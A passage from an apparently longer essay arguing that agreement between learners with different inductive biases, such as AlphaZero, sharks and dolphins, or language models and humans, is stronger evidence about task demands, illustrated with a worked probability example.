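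People and machines can share an ability without sharing the parts behind it. AlphaZero, for example, plays board games with a built-in search that, as Marcus observes, is more specific to those games than anything people are likely to be born with. Human players therefore probably have no innate counterpart to this search.

### When unlike learners agree

In a commentary, Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both hunt fish, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald expect more agreement in the case of language, and add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from studying sharks even if the mechanisms differed.

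Sharks and dolphins share a streamlined body, although dolphins descend from land mammals. Two species of dolphin might have this shape only because they inherited it from the same ancestor. That can't explain why sharks have it too, so the more likely cause is the demands of moving quickly through water. Similarly, when learners with different inductive biases agree on a feature, that is stronger evidence that the feature reflects what they learned from than when similar learners agree. Invented numbers can illustrate how much stronger.

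Suppose two learners both develop a feature, and we initially thought there was a 50% chance that the task requires it. If the task requires the feature, every successful learner will have it; otherwise, a learner has it only if its biases happen to favour it, which has probability 0.5. If the two learners have the same biases, the second provides no further evidence, and the probability that the task requires the feature rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. If their biases are independent, it rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. If the task requires the feature, that counts against step 4, because learners with quite different endowments would develop it anyway.

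Training on human text weakens this argument, because a language model can pick up a feature from people. Suppose that when the task doesn't require the feature, human biases still favour it with probability 0.5. If people have it, a model trained on their text acquires it with probability 0.9. The probability that both have it without the task requiring it is then 0.45 instead of 0.25, so finding it in both raises the probability that the task requires it to only 69%. Although the model's architecture is very different from a brain, its agreement with people is only slightly stronger evidence than a second person's would be.

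AlphaZero is a better source of independent evidence because it learned from its own games rather than human ones. If it developed a concept that human chess players also use, it couldn't have copied the concept from their games, although its programmers did give it the rules and the board.

Language models have no such independent source, since their training text comes from people. Researchers might get around this by removing from the training text a regularity that all human languages share, then checking whether it reappears in the model's sentences. This would resemble the case of the deaf children who developed a more systematic grammar than the inconsistent signing they learned from.
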